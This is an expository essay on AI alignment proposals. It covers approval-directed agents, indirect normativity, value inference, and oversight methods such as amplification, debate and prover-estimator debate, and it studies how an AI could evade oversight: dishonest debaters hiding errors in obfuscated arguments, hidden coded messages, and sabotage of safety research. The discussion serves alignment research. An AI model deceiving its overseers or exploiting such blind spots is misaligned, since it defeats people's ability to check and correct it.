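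An AI that rejects every plan people can't assess loses the good plans along with the bad ones. Imagine 100 such plans, of which 80 are worth +10 each and 20 are worth −20 each, the same proportions as in the off-switch game. Accepting them all would bring 400, and an informed overseer could pick out the good ones for 800. The cautious AI gets 0. But if each bad plan is worth less than −40, rejecting everything is better than accepting everything, and most people would give up savings on electricity to avoid a plan that would poison the town's children. The decision depends on how bad the worst plans are and how common they are, which people can't assess.

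An AI can reduce the loss by investigating plans that its caution would otherwise rule out. It could try the disinfectant on a length of old pipe, or ask the manager about lead in a glass of water instead of about the whole scheme. These steps help when a small test resembles the full plan and she can judge the result. They would do little for the aquifer, where the effects take centuries to appear.

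Holding back can also be dangerous. If the reservoir is running low, doing nothing leads to dry taps, but the plan that would prevent this drains the marsh. The town may never have experienced anything like either outcome. To compare their worst cases, the AI would have to know how bad the manager thinks a summer without water would be relative to losing the marsh, and she hasn't decided.

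## Inferring something other than final goals

The water manager hasn't decided what the marsh is worth, but she can say whether she wants a particular sluice opened this afternoon. An AI could try to infer what she wants done next without working out what she ultimately cares about. Or it could try to infer what she would conclude about the marsh after all the study and reflection she could want. Christiano has proposed versions of both.

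### What she wants done next

In an essay on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, he describes three designs he calls *act-based agents*. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action she would tell it to take. A *narrow value learner* takes the action she would prefer, which it infers from her current aims, such as keeping the pressure steady this week. All three rely on her short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what she wants now as a step towards something else.

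An approval-directed agent chooses the action *a* with the highest V(a), where

V(a) = how good the overseer would consider *a* to be, upon reflection

An approval-directed agent needs a score only for the action it is considering, whereas most of the methods in earlier sections need one for every state or outcome. Consequences still matter, because people mostly approve of actions whose results they expect to like, but the overseer weighs them herself.

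It isn't clear where short-term preferences end. A chess player may want to castle, keep her bishop, win the game, earn respect for her research team and live a fulfilling life, and each of these wishes is longer-term than the one before. Christiano admits he doesn't know what the important difference is between the shortest-term wishes and the longest-term ones.

A comment on Arbital describes a user who says "paint all the cars pink". A machine that took this as its goal might repaint every car in the country. An act-based agent takes the order as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. Turning more cars pink counts in a step's favour, but the agent also takes into account other things she would consider, such as who owns the car. If she rejects plans with huge side effects, the agent learns to avoid such plans.

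### How rough the model can be

Christiano thinks that act-based agents can tolerate a poor model of people. Even the vaguest understanding of a person is enough to predict that she wouldn't approve of being killed, wouldn't order it and wouldn't prefer it. A slightly better model also predicts that she wants the AI to ask when it is unsure and not to manipulate her. If the AI does these things, people will correct its other mistakes. Christiano therefore thinks that a wide range of models around the right one would be acceptable.

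Approval can also give an AI a reason to switch itself off. In the off-switch game, the AI waits for its overseer's decision only if it expects that decision to improve the result. An approval-directed agent shuts down when firmly ordered to because its overseer would approve, even if it believes it could serve her better by carrying on.

According to Christiano's comments on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict a person might learn the general rule that she approves of whatever maximises expected utility. If the system's notion of utility differed slightly from hers, it could recommend killing her and also predict that she would approve. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and he thinks a machine could fairly easily detect that it was bad, or at least uncertain.

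Ryan Carey, another commenter, pointed out that the danger depends on how the agent uses its model. Suppose it considers a million actions, all about equally likely to come from a person, and its model wrongly gives one disastrous action the highest score. An agent that picks actions at random, as a person might, has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the disaster. One that picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% has a one-in-10,000 chance. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action chooses the disaster every time.

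Even without this problem, the crater argument covers only actions that people can see are bad. A rough model of the manager correctly predicts both that she would refuse to be killed and that she would approve the disinfectant.

### A diamond in one of two boxes

Christiano says that to evaluate an action well enough to guide an AI, the overseer must know everything the AI knows, but doesn't need to know more. In his example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer could find out which one by reflecting for long enough. But to reward the right choice, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

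Suppose the AI's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence approves of A, so an approval-directed AI picks A and finds the diamond 70% of the time. If she has secretly looked inside the boxes, the AI predicts a 70% chance that she will approve of A, and still picks A. But suppose she has seen only the part of the evidence that points to B. She then approves of B, and an AI that can predict her opinion picks B and finds the diamond only 30% of the time, even though its own evidence favors A.

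The manager is in this last position with the disinfectant, because the AI knows about the lead pipes and she doesn't. The words "upon reflection" in the definition of V should cover her case, since she would change her mind if she reflected with the AI's knowledge. But Christiano prefers to build such an agent by training it on judgements that people actually make, and the manager approves the disinfectant. He therefore wants other AI systems to help her learn what the AI knows, which the next section examines.

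The requirement is also too weak in the marsh case. The manager already knows everything the AI knows about that plan and still can't tell whether it is good. She might approve of waiting, but the residents need water now.

Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that people have to be roughly the AI's intellectual peers to use them wisely. He thinks this may be realistic, because an overseer can use other AI systems, delegate decisions to people she trusts, and safely take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. But if people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent doesn't take it. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude the timetable for forty pumps. Christiano intends the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is now.

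Taylor, who wrote the replies about heroin in the previous section, sees an advantage in predicting people over short periods, because engineers can compare the predictions with what people actually do. If an approval-directed system predicts that the manager will approve of draining a reservoir and she is furious, they know at once that its model is wrong. They wouldn't notice a problem with the disinfectant, because the system correctly predicts that she will approve of it. To catch such errors, they could take a random sample of approved actions, give independent investigators several months to study each one, and then ask her again. If she withdrew many of her approvals, that would show that the AI had learned her uninformed opinion. Keeping them all wouldn't rule this out, because the investigators might have missed the same things she did.

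### The result of a long deliberation

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was an earlier attempt to define a goal for an AI that would act on the whole future. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a process that would arrive at the right goal, without stating the goal itself. Christiano didn't consider his version an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

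The process is a simulation of a person in a virtual environment, where she can think for an extremely long time. At the end, she writes down a utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise whatever she writes. The simulation would take far too long to run, so the AI has to reason about what it would produce. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler statement of the same idea. The utility of a possible world *w* is

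U(w) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

Under this definition, the manager's present ignorance doesn't distort the target. Her reflective self would know about the lead pipes, have had time to develop concepts for the living system in the aquifer, and have thought about people three centuries away. Christiano wants an AI to choose the action with the highest expected utility, given its uncertainty about what she would conclude.

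Whether the AI drains the marsh would then depend on its forecast of what the long deliberation would approve. Suppose draining is worth +10 if the deliberation would approve and −20 if it wouldn't. An AI that gives approval a probability of 60% expects 6 − 8 = −2 from draining, so it keeps the marsh. At 70%, it expects 7 − 6 = +1 and drains it. The deliberation will never be held, so nobody can check which forecast is more accurate.

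Christiano later worried that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about a goal as abstract as the one in his 2012 definition. A more minor concern was that the definition relies on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones. He also came to think that it demands an extreme amount of reflection. To judge a future that spans billions of years, a person would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows, become a radically different and wiser person, and settle every open question about what she values. She has to know only what the AI knows to judge a single action, and this difference is one of his main reasons for preferring act-based agents.

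The choice of process may also affect the result. According to a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai*, Christiano's design has the advantage of depending less on any theory of what morality is. But the same comment suggests that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined, and that their surroundings, including the competition for status, shape much of what those norms leave open. Some people may even want to freeze their moral views, and a simulation that made them reflect further would produce a conclusion they didn't want it to look for.

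Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a related difficulty in explaining how a machine could learn its final values. The machine seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. The manager has the same difficulty if she cares about both the marsh and the water supply for their own sake and has to compare them. Either she already has a standard for comparing them, which the deliberation can uncover, or the deliberation has to create one.

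### Preferences about how to deliberate

Christiano attributes to Russell the view that an AI could learn the right process from people, because they have preferences about how to deliberate as well as about outcomes. The AI could infer those preferences and follow them. For example, the manager might always get a second opinion before an expensive repair, refuse to sign contracts on the day she first sees them, and distrust advice from anyone who earns a commission. An AI that had learned these habits would arrange for her to hear from ecologists as well as engineers about the aquifer, and wouldn't press her for an answer that afternoon.

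This is a promising use of IRL because she understands these choices much better than she understands microbes. She knows what it is like to sign something in haste and regret it. She can also have a view about who should explain the living system to her without having one about the system itself.

Her habits come from dealing with people, though, and may not protect her from an AI. A second adviser gives her a second opinion only if it can disagree with the first, and two copies of the same system might not disagree. She may also have no preference about whether an AI should choose the order in which she hears the arguments, because she has never had reason to think the order matters. The AI would then have to predict what she would think about deliberation if she deliberated about it, and for that it would need to know how she wanted to carry out that deliberation.

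The AI would still have to distinguish what she wants from her mistakes. If she never reads reports longer than two pages, she may think short reports are best, or she may just be too busy for long ones.

Experiments could show that a deliberation process was failing, but not that it was right. Researchers could give several groups of residents the same facts about the marsh in different orders and let each group deliberate for a month. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, the process wouldn't define a single considered judgement for the AI to infer. If the groups agreed, they might still share a mistake. Researchers could also tell participants afterwards how the process had influenced them. If many said they would have refused to take part had they known, the AI would have misjudged how they wanted to deliberate.

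### Whether there is a utility function to recover

Both of these proposals avoid recovering a utility function directly from behaviour. In an online exchange about act-based and goal-directed systems, one commenter argued that avoiding this is unnecessary. The commenter proposed defining a formal measure, I(A, U), of how intelligently an agent A pursues a utility function U. Given a person's behaviour, a computer would then look for the U that she pursues most intelligently.

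The commenter imagined humanity meeting a species of intelligent aliens with their own values and biases. If the aliens cooperated, and thousands of brilliant people studied them for generations, the researchers would presumably come to understand what the aliens valued. They could then repeat this with another species, and the work would start to resemble the discovery of physical laws. Since mathematicians have a formal account of how to infer laws from observations, there should be one for values too. Otherwise, nobody could know the values of a mind unlike their own, which the commenter found implausible. The commenter also argued that without real values, no choice could be right or wrong. People who notice a bias in themselves tend to say they did something stupid, which suggests that the bias hindered some goal they had.

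Christiano, who sees the brain as many interacting processes, doubted that any fixed utility function describes even his own behaviour. The processes may have different preferences, and a person's preferences may change over time or depend on which options are available. She may also have conflicting preferences about what to prefer, and how she resolves them may depend on the path her reflection takes. Her decisions can still be better or worse in all these cases, so Christiano thought that someone who doubts the utility function can still believe in right and wrong.

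Two more recent works make similar arguments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic in AI alignment, and rejects the claims that people approximately maximise a utility function and that rational agents must do so. A comment on *Agency is not a natural kind* says that a utility function for actual human behaviour would be at least about as complex as the human genome, and that people's choices sometimes don't fit one at all. Suppose the manager would pay a little to swap the marsh for a new reservoir, the reservoir for cheap water, and cheap water for the marsh. She could pay for all three swaps and end up where she started. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give each option a higher number than itself.

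The commenter replied that a utility function only has to be a good guide to what people should do, whether or not it describes what they do. Christiano agreed that there are utility functions that would make people happy if maximised. They disagreed about whether anyone could find one by solving an inverse problem on human behaviour.

### Running the measure backwards

Researchers who later pursued a similar approach measure a person's intelligence by how often a random policy would do at least as well as her own under a given utility function. The rarer this is, the more intelligent she is with respect to that function. The measure gives an awkward result for the manager who flushes the mains by day and waits at night. If a policy only specifies whether she flushes or waits at each of those times, there are four possible policies.

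| What she might want | Policies that do at least as well as hers |
|---|---|
| Flushing, day and night | 3 of 4 |
| Waiting, day and night | 3 of 4 |
| Exactly what she does | 1 of 4 |
| The opposite of what she does | 4 of 4 |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 |

The measure rules out the last two explanations, but it favours the degenerate one in which she wants exactly what she does. It also can't distinguish the natural guess from its reverse, because she flushes only half the time. More evidence of competence would help distinguish them. If she also flushed in the evening, four of the eight possible policies would do at least as well as hers at flushing, and seven would do at least as well at waiting.

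To avoid the degenerate explanation, these researchers also prefer simple utility functions. "Flush the mains" is simpler than "flush by day and wait at night", so the natural guess can score higher if simplicity is given enough weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because they measured the simplicity of the planner and the reward function together. But the engineers have to decide how much weight to give simplicity relative to competence, and they can't work that out from her behaviour. A comment on *Finding goals in the world model*, which takes this approach, raises the same concern about inferring a person's policy and utility function together.

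The disinfectant example is harder. If the manager is assumed to want only clear water, her utility function is simpler and her approval looks more intelligent than if she is assumed to want to avoid lead as well. Both parts of the method therefore favour the wrong answer, unless the measure of intelligence accounts for what she knew.

The commenter gave the example of a patient who starts out 90% sure that homeopathic pills work. When she is in a hurry, she takes one. When she has time to think, she realises that a controlled trial is good evidence, looks up the result and takes a conventional pill. If she is usually in a hurry, most of her choices favour homeopathy. But a program that models her initial mistake can explain both kinds of choice by inferring that she wants whichever pill works, and it would then give her the conventional one. The commenter believed that this kind of inference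 would recover what people would do after long deliberation, without anyone having to specify how they should deliberate. But the commenter conceded that a program that estimates her beliefs and goals together might fit the data too closely and get both wrong.

Christiano tested the idea on a committee. If its members have utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, and they always choose so that nobody could gain without someone else losing, then some weighted sum c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … explains their choices. The commenter offered this sum as the committee's goal. Christiano objected that almost no real committee has reached such an efficient compromise. He couldn't see how a program could find the compromise its members were heading for except by predicting their deliberation, which the method was meant to do without.

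They also disagreed about how to train such a program. The commenter proposed training it first on simulated agents with known utility functions, much as Schwarzer and colleagues later did with simulated robots, and then applying it to people. Christiano answered that the simulated agents would have to look just like people to the AI. An AI can tell that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve them in a human way, so it would notice if the simulated agents couldn't solve them. He expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate agents that humanlike.

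Even a complete and correct utility function might not be enough to judge a proposal. Christiano gave the example of someone who would be very unhappy if an AI's output contained a hidden coded message. Her utility function is easy to state, but a well-hidden message looks exactly like random text, so she can't use the function to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Taylor mainly objected that nobody would find out if the method failed. A program that extracts values gets no feedback on whether they are the right ones, so its designers would more or less have to solve cognitive science on the first attempt. The commenter agreed that testing would be very hard, and suggested using a powerful AI to determine which of two precisely described situations the inferred utility function ranks higher. If the function ranked a poisoned town above a healthy one, the engineers would know it was wrong.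 This test works only for situations simple enough to describe and judge, and a function could pass every such test and still be wrong about the aquifer.

Researchers could also check whether a person pursues any goal consistently enough to make inferring it worthwhile. *Measuring goal-directedness* proposes a measure of how far a system can be seen as optimising a goal, whereas IRL infers which goal it is. Researchers can apply the measure without knowing the goal in advance. If people scored low on it outside a few narrow tasks, that would support Christiano's doubts.

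Some positions fall between the two. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Armstrong discussed a research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. Whoever does the synthesis has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences, so part of the result comes from the method rather than from the person's existing preferences.

### Questions that AI may not help with

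Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how the commenter's plan would handle aliens who think their values depend on unsolved philosophical problems. Researchers could wait for the aliens to solve the problems, find an algorithm for philosophical reasoning, rely on their own philosophical abilities, learn to do philosophy as the aliens do, or simulate some aliens until the simulated aliens found the answers. The commenter said the plan was closest to the last option. Suppose the aliens agree that red cubes are sacred but disagree about blue ones. If they would eventually conclude that blue cubes are sacred too, an AI that could predict this should already treat blue cubes as sacred.

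That example assumes the aliens would all reach the same conclusion. The manager cannot assume such agreement about people three centuries away, since philosophers still disagree about how much future people count.

Dai also worries that philosophical judgement may be the ability AI helps least. An AI can show the manager that a disinfectant dissolves lead by running water through an old pipe, but it can't show her in a similar way how much the future residents matter. If AI improves her knowledge of chemistry much faster than her judgement about such questions, it will bring her more and more plans she can understand in detail but can't evaluate. An act-based agent would then rely on judgement that had hardly improved, while an AI that followed her considered judgement would have to predict the kind of thinking people are least able to check.

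Researchers could test Dai's worry by giving people AI help with factual and ethical questions about the same plan, then later asking them to review their answers. It would support his worry if the help led to stable agreement on the facts while people's ethical answers kept changing with the assistant they used.

Christiano thought people can leave such questions until they bear directly on a decision where a mistake would be very bad. His example was a small chance of a very large payoff, where it matters how well people understand that particular trade-off. Ideally, the development of AI wouldn't depend on settling these questions for their own sake. The manager could then run her waterworks for years without a theory of what she owes to future people, though she would need at least part of one before deciding whether to drain the marsh.

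## Helping the overseer to judge

If somebody had told the water manager about the lead pipes, she would have rejected the disinfectant, and her refusal would have been good evidence of what she wants. An AI could have learned from it with ordinary IRL, without modelling false beliefs. Several proposals therefore keep the inference method and aim to improve the judgements it uses, by giving the overseer AI assistants that find out what matters about a plan. This is called *assisted evaluation*. It is one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

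*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two aims that people pursue under the name "scalable oversight". Some want a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, while others want a check that catches a model in use when it states something false or does something bad.

### Assistants that help to train their successors

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure called *recursive reward modelling*. It trains an agent with an ordinary reward model, then repeats this on harder and harder tasks.

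1. The person trains an agent on a task whose results she can judge by herself.
2. She moves on to a harder task. The agent she has already trained helps her judge the results, for example by summarising data or solving smaller problems that she hands over. Her feedback trains a new agent.
3. The new agent helps her with a task that is harder still, and so on.

Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel properly means reading all of it, which makes feedback slow and expensive. But assistants can summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how well the prose flows, and each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel.

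The water manager could start with an agent that predicts what a chemical does to a length of old pipe, because a laboratory can check its predictions. She could then use that agent's reports to rate whole plans for treating the water. She would still be judging results, but she would know more about them. This would be enough for her to judge the disinfectant if one of her assistants reported on the pipes.

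Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Their approach also requires the evaluation to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, the next agent may change it in any direction. For example, this could happen to the amount of lead if the assistants reported only on taste, cost and clarity. They suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

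Errors may accumulate from one agent to the next. If each generation of assistants has a 5% chance of overlooking something important, and no later generation recovers it, the chance that nothing is missing after ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If critics catch half of the omissions, that chance rises to about 78%.

Leike and colleagues list introducing a new gene into an ecosystem among the things people can't evaluate directly, because its effects appear so late. The microbes in the aquifer are a similar case. Good assistants could forecast the wells' yield and the water's purity for centuries ahead. But the manager would still have to rate the result, and if she has no attitude to the living system, a better forecast wouldn't give her one.

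### Breaking a question into smaller ones

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) prefer helping a person over using IRL when a task is too hard for her to judge alone. IRL would need a model of human thought that could predict what she would prefer without her limitations. They expect such a model to be extremely complex and consider it unidentifiable.

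Their alternative, *iterated amplification*, has the person do the extra thinking in small pieces. Amplify^H(X) stands for the person, H, working with several copies of the AI, X.

1. H receives a question that is too hard for her. She thinks of a useful sub-question, and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of sub-questions, she writes an answer to the original question.
2. X trains to give the same answer directly, without going through the sub-questions.
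3. H takes a new question with the improved X to help her, and the cycle repeats.

X answers at random at first, so H can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. Once X has learned to answer those simple questions, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. With five sub-questions at each of four levels, one answer can depend on the answers to 625 questions at the lowest level. To save H time, another model learns to imitate how she picks sub-questions and combines the answers.

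H never has to judge a whole plan at once. She decides what to ask and how to interpret the answers, and X is supposed to learn her values from these choices. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads her to ask how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which they divide further into questions about interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences".

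An economist can look up the interest rates, but the question about time preferences is the one the manager has never settled about the marsh. Amplification could bring her to it quickly and separate it from the factual questions about the plan, but she would still have to answer it. Amplification is more promising in the case of the disinfectant. If she asks what could go wrong, a copy of X may have learned from earlier rounds to ask what the water touches on its way to the tap.

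Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program took the place of H and broke the questions down. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a system that trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. The program supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 breakdowns for each task, while the comparison system needed tens of millions of correct examples.

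This shows that X can improve in stable steps without anyone giving it the right answers. But a program broke down the questions, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that people can break down real ones. They find it encouraging that human organisations often outperform individuals. The copies of X also have an easier task than an organisation's members, because they have no conflicting interests and their collaboration can be very inefficient. X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

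### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In *debate*, two AIs compete to find the sub-questions that matter. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Both AIs see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and both train to win as often as possible.

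"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate has followed the one line of argument that the decision turned out to depend on, without either AI listing the merits of every destination.

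The same approach could expose the lead. Suppose Alice claims that the disinfectant adds no lead to the water in any of the town's 1,024 streets, and Bob knows of one street where it does. He points to the half of the town that contains this street, then to the correct half of that half, and so on. After ten steps, they disagree about a single street, and the manager can have its tap water tested and judge that one measurement without knowing any chemistry.

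Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to show how far this could go. They replace the judge with a fast program H that outputs 1 when Alice has convinced it. If Alice makes a statement *x* about the question *q* and Bob makes a reply *y*, Alice can win whenever

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is something she can say that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for all", which lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

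Human judges are slow and make mistakes, and real AIs don't play perfectly. Irving and colleagues say that debate depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. They also built a game in which people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog and can reveal only one pixel. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they played the game only informally.

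A judge can sometimes check an argument that contains terms she doesn't understand. If both debaters accept that all left adjoints are unique and that a certain functor is a left adjoint, she can conclude that the functor is unique without knowing what either term means. The manager could follow an argument about the aquifer in the same way, so debate comes closer than the other procedures to handling plans for which she has no concepts. But Irving and colleagues warn that people often reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to such rules. Even if she could check every step from the microbes to "the rock will be in state K", she wouldn't know whether to want state K.

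The judge might also be biased. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may never persuade the judge otherwise. Irving and colleagues suggest training the judges, choosing better ones or taking a majority vote. A vote removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but not a bias they share. Irving later described systematic bias as a big issue, because it can make the underlying human reasoning unsafe before anybody trains an AI to approximate it. He mentions using AI for safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

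An October 2026 paper, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, reaches the conclusion in its title. Its instructions to the debating models fix the evidence and conclusion of each speech, while a separate "style plan" governs how the speech connects them. This lets researchers test whether presentation alone influences a judge.

### What all three procedures assume

Recursive reward modelling, amplification and debate all assume that the task of judging a plan can be split into parts, and that a person with help can judge each part. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes that every answer people rely on will be traceable to something a person fully understood.

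The manager's plans differ in how well they fit this assumption. She already understands night-time filling, so it doesn't need dividing. The pump timetable is easy to divide into forecasts of pressure, cost and wear, even if nobody can explain why pump 17 is off at dawn. The disinfectant plan can be divided too, as long as somebody thinks to consider the pipes. For the aquifer and the marsh, she can get help with the factual parts, but they also raise a question about her own values that she hasn't answered, and dividing that question further may not make it easier.

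### Flaws that nobody can find

Even purely factual questions can be hard to break down well. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates between people with human judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and thought it might seriously limit both debate and amplification, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post.

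For example, let N be the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that N isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that N is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers between 1 and N into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he picks an interval at random, he will almost certainly pick one where Alice is right.

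The same thing could happen with the disinfectant. Alice goes through a thousand chemical reactions to argue that it is harmless, and gets one wrong. Bob knows from animal tests that the water is poisonous, but he doesn't know which reaction she got wrong, so he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it. The manager can't take his word that there is a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

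In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because such an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that an AI can check is short.

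Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the false one. He only says how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim, says whether his probability is too low or too high, and has to divide that sub-claim in turn. When they reach something a person can judge, Alice earns

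a · (z − p)

where *p* is Bob's probability, *z* is 1 if the person finds the sub-claim true and 0 if not, and *a* is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". In the earlier rounds, Bob's probabilities for the next level down take the place of the person's verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she earns nothing and her hidden error no longer helps her. If all ten were true and she knew it, she would earn 0.1 every time.

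Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than hers whose probabilities she can't beat on average. This holds even if her argument is obfuscated. For an honest Alice to win, they also require that she can answer every sub-question her argument raises and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ · ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

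For example, suppose Alice argues that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies of it find that it does. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If she instead uses ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because ten separate doubts of 1% can add up to 10%. The claim that no street in town has lead in its water is fragile in the same way, because it fails if any one of 1,024 statements is false. An argument from many independent tests on old pipes would be more stable.

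Bob may need much more computation when an argument is less stable. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Bob has to estimate more precisely when the payoff is smaller, so for the same reliability, the paper's upper limit on his computation is about 1,500 times higher when ρ is 10 than when it is 4. The limit also contains the factor 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level, and this factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims. A real estimator might manage with less computation, but the theorem is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

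If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. The manager would miss some good plans but would be safer from bad ones.

An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-authored the version dated July 2026.

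In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about the new method, Beth Barnes wrote that the technical work had really impressed her. The comments also include the view that the result shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. One reply asked whether the worry was that the theorem proves only that a good Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice because training would still have to find him.

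All these theorems assume that the person judges the final sub-claim correctly. That is reasonable when the sub-claim is about a bottle of tap water. But if it is "losing the marsh is worth it for the sake of the present residents", the rules still require the manager to answer yes or no, and the debaters will be scored on an answer that she might reverse next week.

### Questions with known answers

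Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments on debate, including those by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues in 2024. Most of this work used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some signs that debate makes the judges more accurate on standard sets of questions.

Researchers have since trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long multiple-choice questions that have known answers and require several steps of reasoning. They traced a failure in the training to places where the conditions of the theorem didn't hold, and don't attribute it merely to the models being too small. They concluded that the incentives in the theory don't match what happens when language models learn by small adjustments.

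Other researchers study how much a strong model can learn from a poor overseer. In studies of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model acts as the overseer. A stronger model trains on the weak model's answers, and the researchers measure whether it outperforms the weak model. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) improves the overseer by training several weak models on human-level problems and combining their outputs piece by piece. Agrawal and colleagues report significant improvements in the stronger model, including on questions unlike those it trained on.

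A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's errors are irregular. If a teacher mislabels a random fifth of water samples, the student may still learn which water is safe, because the correct rule explains the labels better than any other simple rule. But if the teacher calls every clear sample safe, the student will probably learn that clear water is safe, for the same reason that training favours the human simulator in the SmartVault.

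Nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they need the answers to score the judge. The questions include which digit an image shows, how far apart two points in a network are, and which option in a multiple-choice test is correct. The experiments therefore measure whether help makes people or models better at checking facts, which is the right test for the disinfectant. They don't measure whether anyone can infer a goal from the helped judgements, or whether help leads a person to a view she would keep.

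*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI from sabotaging research inside an AI company. The developer must show that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay about as honest after deployment, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The paper's online summary lists further ingredients that are still missing or uncertain, including a solution to obfuscated arguments and "good human input".

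### Can the helpers keep up?

Yudkowsky doubts that procedures like amplification can work at all. He explained why in an online reply to a set of questions and answers about Christiano's research, and Christiano answered several of his objections.

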